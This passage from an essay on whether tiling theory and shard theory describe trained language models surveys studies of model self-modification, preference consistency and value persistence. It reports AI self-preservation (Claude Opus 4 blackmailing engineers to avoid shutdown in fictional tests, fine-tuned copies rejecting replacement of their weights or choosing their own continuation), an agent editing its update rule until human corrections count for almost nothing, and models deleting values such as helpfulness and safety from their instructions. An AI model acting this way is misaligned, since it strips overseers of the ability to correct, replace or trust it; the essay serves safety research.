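This suggests a new kind of value drift. In a logical inductor, traders gain wealth by predicting well. If that wealth gave them influence over actions, the agent's values would shift towards those of its best forecasters as it learned, even if no trader planned this. For example, the home trader might gain control because it predicted the weather better. A designer could prevent this by keeping separate accounts for beliefs and values, but would then have to decide how traders gain influence over values.

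*Market Logic I* (2025), a later essay by Demski, generalises the market in ways that might help. Traders can buy and sell goods of any kind, not only bets on statements, and they need not be rational. That seems closer to shards, which may be little more than bundles of habits. But the traders still have no values of their own, and their wealth changes only as prices change. Demski also notes that a wealthy enough trader can hold a price fixed by betting against every attempt to move it, which is another form of one-sided control.

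*Seeking Collaborators* starts from Andrew Critch's work on an AI that serves several people with different values. Critch shows that the AI's policy is Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other policy would make one person better off without making someone else worse off. Both takeovers in the example and the merger are Pareto-optimal, so this condition does not distinguish a fair bargain from a seizure of power. Demski wants to add fairness ideas from bargaining and voting theory, to ensure that the outcome is not catastrophic by the standards of anyone involved. The AI must also discourage people from exaggerating their preferences. In the auction, for example, the work trader could get its way at home by bidding more than four times its true points.

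Demski also wants a proper tiling result for an AI of this kind that gives each party a reason to trust the system beyond the fact that it wastes nothing. Such a theorem would have to show that neither trader would change the auction's rules if it could, even on a day when the other was absent.

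## Whether either notion applies to trained networks

The agent with two shards could foresee what each edit would do and decide whether to make it. But when a network is trained, the training algorithm applies each update whether or not the network would approve. Tiling theorems concern changes that an agent chooses, so a theorem could be true of a network without determining what its next checkpoint will be like.

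### Changes that a network does not choose

A network influences its training when its own behaviour supplies the data. Suppose engineers use reinforcement learning to make a model comply with a kind of request that it usually refuses. If the model complies once in every 100 attempts, 10,000 attempts give the algorithm 100 compliant answers to reward, and compliance will become more common. If it never complies, the algorithm has no compliant answers to reward, although penalties for refusing could still push the model towards some other behaviour. A value is therefore somewhat protected from this kind of training if the model always acts on it, but even rare exceptions remove most of that protection.

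In *supervised fine-tuning*, engineers supply the answers, and the algorithm makes those answers more likely whatever the model would have said. The diamond AI's methods of protecting its values therefore don't work here unless the model can refuse to take part or interfere with training. Several of the experiments below use supervised fine-tuning to change what a model appears to value.

Networks don't choose their updates, so developers can correct a model whatever its present values are. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026), in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, worry that self-modifying agents could remove this advantage. They call an agent *teachable* if it can still learn from new human corrections after any self-modification that its developers permit. In their example, an agent learns from both task reward and human correction, and gradually edits its update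 rule until corrections count for almost nothing. It keeps improving at its tasks, so behavioural tests would not reveal the problem. The agent need not be hostile to do this, since it has a reason to discount corrections that lower its reward. Wang and colleagues support their argument with theory and a small synthetic study, and do not claim to have observed this failure in a deployed system.

Some current agents choose some of the changes to their own instructions, memory or code, and sometimes to their weights (a network's parameters). According to *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026), these systems generally accept a change because it scores better on some test, and people usually design the test. Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Gödel machine*, a theoretical design, would rewrite its code only after proving that the rewrite was an improvement,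 much as the dam controller A₁ acts only on proof. The builders of practical systems have dropped the proof requirement.

The table compares what the two theories need with what current systems have.

| Condition | Which argument needs it | Current systems |
|---|---|---|
| One utility function in every situation | Theorem 3 and the argument about an agent with one goal | Larger models' answers fit one fairly well when every question has the same form |
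| Certainty about one's own decision rule | Theorem 3 | Partial self-knowledge, often wrong |
| Changes that the agent chooses | All the tiling results | Edits to instructions, memory and code, and in one recent experiment to weights, but not ordinary training |
| Values active only in some contexts | Shard theory | Direct evidence from a small network, and behaviour in large models that varies with the situation |
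| A self-model good enough to foresee value drift | The strong shard's veto and the values handshake | Models can test an edit, but often misjudge it |
| Influence over later training | The strong shard's veto | Some in reinforcement learning, none when engineers supply the answers |

### Models that edit their own weights

Fan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, come closest to the situation that tiling theory describes. They gave four open models from one family, with 2, 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters, access to their own weights and their graded answers to practice maths problems. Each model could read and change its weights and run itself up to 20 times, but it could not use gradients or a training algorithm. To judge an edit, it could compare its results on the same problems with and without the edit, using the same random seeds.

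The largest model's best edit to itself raised its accuracy from 57.2% to 63.8% on 490 problems it had never seen, partly because it less often repeated itself until it ran out of space. In the stricter version of the experiment, the researchers' software also tested each edit on reserved problems before the model decided whether to submit it. The model withdrew its edit in five of the first eight sessions.

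The smaller models could not do this. The 2-billion model made no edit. The 4-billion model made edits that left it unable to solve any of its test problems, and withdrew them. The 9-billion model submitted an edit despite its test results, and its accuracy fell from 47.5% to zero. Like Arbital's less capable paperclip maximiser, these models could not reliably make safe edits.

The 27-billion model approves a successor only if it tests better than the current version. But Fan and colleagues chose accuracy as the aim and did not measure the model's values. An edit that raised the maths score and weakened a safeguard would have passed. The Gandhi argument also assumes that an agent can foresee the effects of a change, whereas a test reveals only the changes that appear in the situations it covers. Each session started from the original weights, so small errors could not add up over a line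 of successors.

In a second task, the model had to repair a copy of itself. The researchers overwrote eight rows of one of the copy's matrices with noise, which left the copy able to solve almost nothing. They told the model only that some values were corrupted. The 27-billion-parameter model found the damaged matrix and wrote new values into it. The copy then solved 33% of the maths problems and regained 83% of the original accuracy on image tasks that the model had not used for the repair.

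Turner's diamond AI would need a skill like this to reverse value drift in a later checkpoint. Drift would be harder to repair than noise because it could be spread across the network and might not lower any score. The repairer here was also an undamaged copy that knew something was wrong, whereas an agent whose own values had drifted might see nothing to fix.

### How well models know themselves

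Zhang and colleagues define full introspection as a system's ability to recover an adequate description of its own workings, simulate them, and use the result to decide what to change. They conclude that current language models have only *quasi-introspection*. The models monitor themselves to some extent, but nobody has shown that they have full access to what produces their behaviour.

Neither theory requires full introspection. A person can be certain that they will take whichever job looks best to them next month without knowing anything about their neurons, and Theorem 3 requires this kind of certainty. The diamond AI could learn to predict its shards from experience. Whether either notion applies to trained networks therefore depends on how well the networks predict the effects of changes to themselves.

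*When LLMs Modify Themselves* provides some evidence on this. Six models repeatedly rewrote their own standing instructions, starting from none. The researcher later checked a sample of edits from the runs where the models aimed to improve themselves. Each model answered one of its own test questions under the old instructions and again under the new ones. It then picked the better answer without knowing which was which, and its choice counted only if it stayed the same when the two answers swapped places.

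| Model | Comparisons | New version better | Old version better | No reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Grok-4 | 20 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| GPT-5.1 | 18 | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

Each model had adopted all of these edits as improvements. GPT-5.1 was wrong more than twice as often as it was right, usually because its instructions had grown longer and its answers wordier. In the 631 notes they left explaining their decisions, the models never considered that a difference between two versions might be due to chance.

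These models date from 2024 and 2025, and the samples are small, but this kind of error matters for both theories. A shard's veto depends on foresight, so an agent that mistakes a neutral or harmful edit for an improvement will not veto it. Theorem 3 does not cover such mistakes, because in its model self-modifying actions always do what the agent expects.

### Preferences that hold together

An agent with one utility function never prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Lucassen, Henry and colleagues (2024) looked for such cycles in GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 in *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment*, a study of how reflective instability might first appear in language models.

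Lucassen and colleagues consider an agent that plans at several levels. For example, an AI might want to look up some figures in order to finish a report, and to finish the report in order to be useful to a company. To plan well, it must *step back* when a plan fails and reconsider the level above. They argue that an ideal planner would step back exactly when reconsidering some level would change what it does next. Suppose the AI would drop its wish to be useful if it ever thought about it. A poor planner might never think about it, but an ideal one would, and its behaviour could then change suddenly. The danger therefore requires both an agent that steps back well and preferences that do not survive examination.

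To measure stepping back, the researchers told the models to solve quadratic equations by factoring and to switch to the quadratic formula if necessary. They interrupted each solution at intervals and asked whether the model should change its approach. GPT-4 became more likely to say yes shortly before it switched, as the theory predicts for a capable planner. GPT-3.5-turbo showed no such pattern. The researchers meant to use only equations that need the formula, but two of the equations they print can be factored, so a switch did not always mean the model had noticed a failing plan.

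The researchers measured whether preferences hold using Dominion, a game in which players buy cards to build a deck. A model chose one card from every pair in a set of six. The researchers then showed it any cycles in its choices and asked it whether to remove them. GPT-4 had far fewer cycles than GPT-3.5-turbo and removed every one it was asked about, while GPT-3.5-turbo kept some.

This gives some support to shard theory's claim that an agent that notices a conflict among its preferences resolves it. However, the models valued the cards as a means of winning. Cyclic preferences among the cards are a mistake about the game, and an AI has reason to correct such mistakes whatever it wants, as with Yudkowsky's example of general relativity. So the experiment cannot show that a model would drop a value it holds for its own sake. Lucassen and colleagues also leave open whether more consistent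 models are settling into a stable willingness to be corrected or moving away from it.

### How far one utility function fits

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, repeated the search for consistency with 23 models and a much wider range of preferences. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as the model receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They showed a model two descriptions at a time and asked which it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B", then asked again with the options swapped.

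They then looked for a utility function that would reproduce the answers. Because a model may answer the same question differently on different occasions, they gave each outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), which measures how much the utility fluctuates. The predicted chance that the model prefers x to y is

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the result into a probability. For instance, if x is 1 point better on average and each variance is 0.5, the model should prefer x about 84% of the time. If the two averages are equal, the prediction is 50%.

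A utility function fitted to some of a model's choices predicted its other choices better in larger models. The largest models' preferences among three outcomes formed a cycle (A over B, B over C, C over A) less than 1% of the time, compared with a quarter of the time for random answers. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, at the average value of its possible results, as an expected utility maximiser would. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models gave the answer with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

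This supports the first condition in the table above, but several features of the method limit how much.

Every question has the same form and comes without a wider situation. If researchers questioned the agent with two shards only when it was at home, its answers would fit the home shard's points perfectly, and they would conclude that it had one utility function, even though it would answer differently at work. Tiling theory predicts a good fit within one setting, and so does shard theory for an agent whose active shards stay the same from question to question. To tell the two theories apart, researchers would have to ask about the same outcomes while the model was doing quite different jobs.

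Averaging over the two orders can also hide what a model is doing. If a model always answers "A", whichever option is listed there, the two orders cancel and the method records an even split. The researchers treat that split as indifference between the outcomes, though the model may not have compared them. This cannot explain the strong preferences of the largest models, but it makes weaker preferences hard to interpret.

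In up to two fifths of the open questions, even the largest models did not choose the option that their fitted utilities ranked highest. So a function that describes a model's answers to paired questions may not be what guides its actions, and both theories concern actions. Mazeika and colleagues also found that larger models' utilities resemble each other more, and suspect that this comes from training on overlapping text. If so, the models may partly be repeating what people usually say about which events are good.

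These points limit what the fit shows about a model's goals, but the fit is still a real finding. Although almost any behaviour maximises some utility function if one describes outcomes finely enough, the researchers fixed the 500 descriptions in advance and tested their predictions on new pairs.

### Whether models want to keep their values

Mazeika and colleagues used the same utilities to measure models' preferences about changes to their own values. They picked two outcomes, described a future in which the model's preference between them had reversed, and measured the utility of that future like any other outcome's. The severity of a reversal is the difference in utility between the two original outcomes, so reversing a strong preference is more severe than reversing a slight one. The larger the model, the lower the utility it assigned to severe reversals compared with mild ones.

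The Gandhi argument predicts this, since someone who judges a new preference by the old one will object most to reversing their strongest preferences. But a model could produce the same pattern by rating how bad each future sounds, without applying the question to its own training. Mazeika and colleagues do not claim that the models resist changes to their values.

*The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* reports a more direct test. The researchers fine-tuned copies of each of five open models on 1,200 short dialogues that defined what "I" refers to, such as the model's weights, goal, preferences or model family. The dialogues contained no wishes or recommended actions. Each copy then had to approve or reject a proposal to replace one of these things while everything else, including its performance, stayed the same.

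The copies became more likely to reject a change to whatever they identified with. Across the five models, the increase averaged 45 percentage points for weights, 24 for preferences and 8 for goals. Most copies became less likely to object to the other changes, so the training did not simply make them more resistant to change in general. A model's resistance to having its values changed can therefore depend on whether it regards those values as part of itself, a possibility neither theory discusses at length.

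The untrained models also answered two questions about a successor, and their answers point in different directions:

- One question asked what relationship the successor should have with the model. In 96% of responses, the models chose a successor that follows the human operator. They made it their own continuation in only 4%.
- Another asked which preferences the successor should have, and offered no option to leave the matter to people. In 98% of responses, the models gave it their own preferences. In most of these, they also trained it to identify with those preferences.

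By the definitions used here, the second answer suggests that the models' preferences are reflectively consistent and perhaps close to stable, at least when the models give up nothing by keeping them. The first answer suggests that the models' deference to people is also close to stable. This deference resembles recursive corrigibility, which requires an agent to accept correction and to build only agents that do the same.

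But the model lost this deference after training it had not chosen. After the dialogues taught copies to identify with their family, goal or preferences, the copies chose the successor that follows the operator in only 41% to 46% of responses, and chose their own continuation in 43% to 48%. An agent may approve only of successors that defer to people and still lose that attitude in ordinary fine-tuning, because its approval plays no part in the update.

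All of these answers were choices among listed options in imagined scenarios, and no model could carry out its choice. Other researchers have found that some models do act to preserve their values during training.

### What models do with values they may rewrite

*Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen, 2026) describes an agent that could revise its written values while it worked. The agent used Claude Opus 5 to improve a program over 15 sessions of up to 30 minutes each. At the start of each session, it read an instruction file that included a short statement of values based on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of human values. For example, an *openness* statement told it to prefer bold changes, and a *conservation* statement told it to reuse proven methods.

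In most of the experiments the researchers restored the original statement before every session. In one follow-up, on a programming contest problem about drawing the best polygon, they let the agent edit the statement and pass the new version on to the next session. They ran each version ten times and compared the average scores:

| Values at the start | Score with fixed values | Score when the agent could edit them |
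|---|---|---|
| Openness | 571,927 | 557,242 |
| Conservation | 511,544 | 536,851 |
| None | 550,220 | 552,375 |

The openness agents scored about 22,000 points more than the agents without values when values were fixed, and about 5,000 more when values were editable. The conservation agents' deficit shrank from about 39,000 points to about 16,000. The statements also grew to several times their original length, and most turned into advice about the particular problem.

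The written values were evidently not reflectively stable. It is less clear how much of the original values remained, because Liang and colleagues compared the scores more closely than the statements. The openness agents still did best and the conservation agents worst, which suggests that the original values remained in part.

An agent may also have treated the statement as a means to an end. If it cares most about getting a good program, it has reason to rewrite a conservation statement that keeps it from finding one, and doing so leaves its deeper goal intact. This resembles Turner's account, in which the values active during the edit decide the outcome. Here those values came from the underlying model and its task, and the statement was text the agent could revise. The experiment cannot show how the agent would treat values it had acquired in training.

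The 54 runs in *When LLMs Modify Themselves* provide similar evidence. Whether a model stopped editing its instructions depended mostly on which model it was. The two Claude models declared that no further change was needed in all 18 of their runs, while GPT-4o did so in one of nine. A model that stops has approved of staying as it is, which is a very simple form of reflective consistency.

The stated values still changed during the runs. In 22 of the 54 runs, a model removed every word for at least one of four core values (honesty, helpfulness, safety and acknowledging uncertainty) that an earlier version of its instructions had included. In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 cut its instructions from 269 words to eight: "Truth over performance. Curiosity as pleasure. Thinking together." Helpfulness was among the values it removed.

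How the models described their values also depended on why they were reflecting. When the researcher asked them to create a better version of themselves, 99% of the instructions they wrote mentioned the user, averaged over models, compared with 31% when the aim was a happier version. One would expect this if some values are active during one kind of reflection but not another, as in the example of the person deciding whether to keep mocking a rival group.

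The researcher also asked five of the models about their values directly, without any rewriting. The values in each model's final instructions resembled its own direct answers more than they resembled any other model's direct answers. This strengthens the suspicion that the models were repeating values from their original training, since their weights stayed fixed throughout. The results might differ if models edited their own weights.

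### Values tied to contexts

In 2023, Turner and several other researchers looked for contextual values in a small network that had learned by reinforcement learning to reach a piece of cheese in a maze. The training mazes always had the cheese in or near the top right corner. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner, depending on the layout. They also found parts of the network that tracked the cheese's position, and could partly steer it by changing the activity there.

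This network is the clearest match for shard theory's picture of a trained network, with two aims that take control in different situations. It provides no evidence about whether those aims would persist, because the network could not think about itself or edit anything, so neither aim could have protected itself from the other.

For large models, the question is whether training in one context changes behaviour in another. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Teaching Claude Why* at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In earlier tests using fictional dilemmas, some models had blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. Claude Opus 4 did so in up to 96% of cases, according to *Teaching Claude why*, Anthropic's shorter account of the work.

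The researchers compared several ways of training this behaviour out. Clauday's *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What* gives some of the figures. Training on good responses to similar dilemmas reduced the blackmail rate from 22% to 15%, and to 3% when the responses also included the ethical reasoning behind them. Training the model to advise people facing their own dilemmas worked equally well with about 3 million tokens (short pieces of text), compared with 85 million tokens of scenarios like those in the test.

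Kutasov and colleagues also found that training directly on cases like the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits. In shard theory's terms, that training built something active only in situations resembling the test. The advice training had a broader effect, since a model that had practised helping other people with their dilemmas behaved better when it faced its own. These results suggest that engineers can make a value active in a broad range of situations, as Turner's first condition requires, by training on situations that differ from the ones they worry about.

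Anthropic's models from Claude Haiku 4.5 onwards never resorted to blackmail in this test. A perfect score on a known test does not show how they would behave in situations unlike any the testers devised, such as deciding how to change themselves. None of these experiments let the models edit their own values, so the results are evidence about how widely a value is active, but not about what a model would do to keep it.

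Earlier training can also affect what a model learns from later training. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) added a stage between a model's initial training on general text and its alignment training. In this stage, the model learns from invented documents that discuss its *model spec*, the developer's written account of how it should behave. Models that had read about different specs could come to hold different values after identical alignment training.

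This bears on the doubt about whether early training in the diamond story would have a lasting influence. Li and colleagues show that early training can shape what later training teaches, at least from one stage to the next. Their result also fits Turner's claim that reward strengthens the concepts a network already uses to make decisions, so the same rewards can produce different values in different networks. But the early values lasted because they changed how the model learned from the same examples. The model did not have to foresee the later training, object to it or approve of it, so values can persist this way in a network that has no view about its successors.
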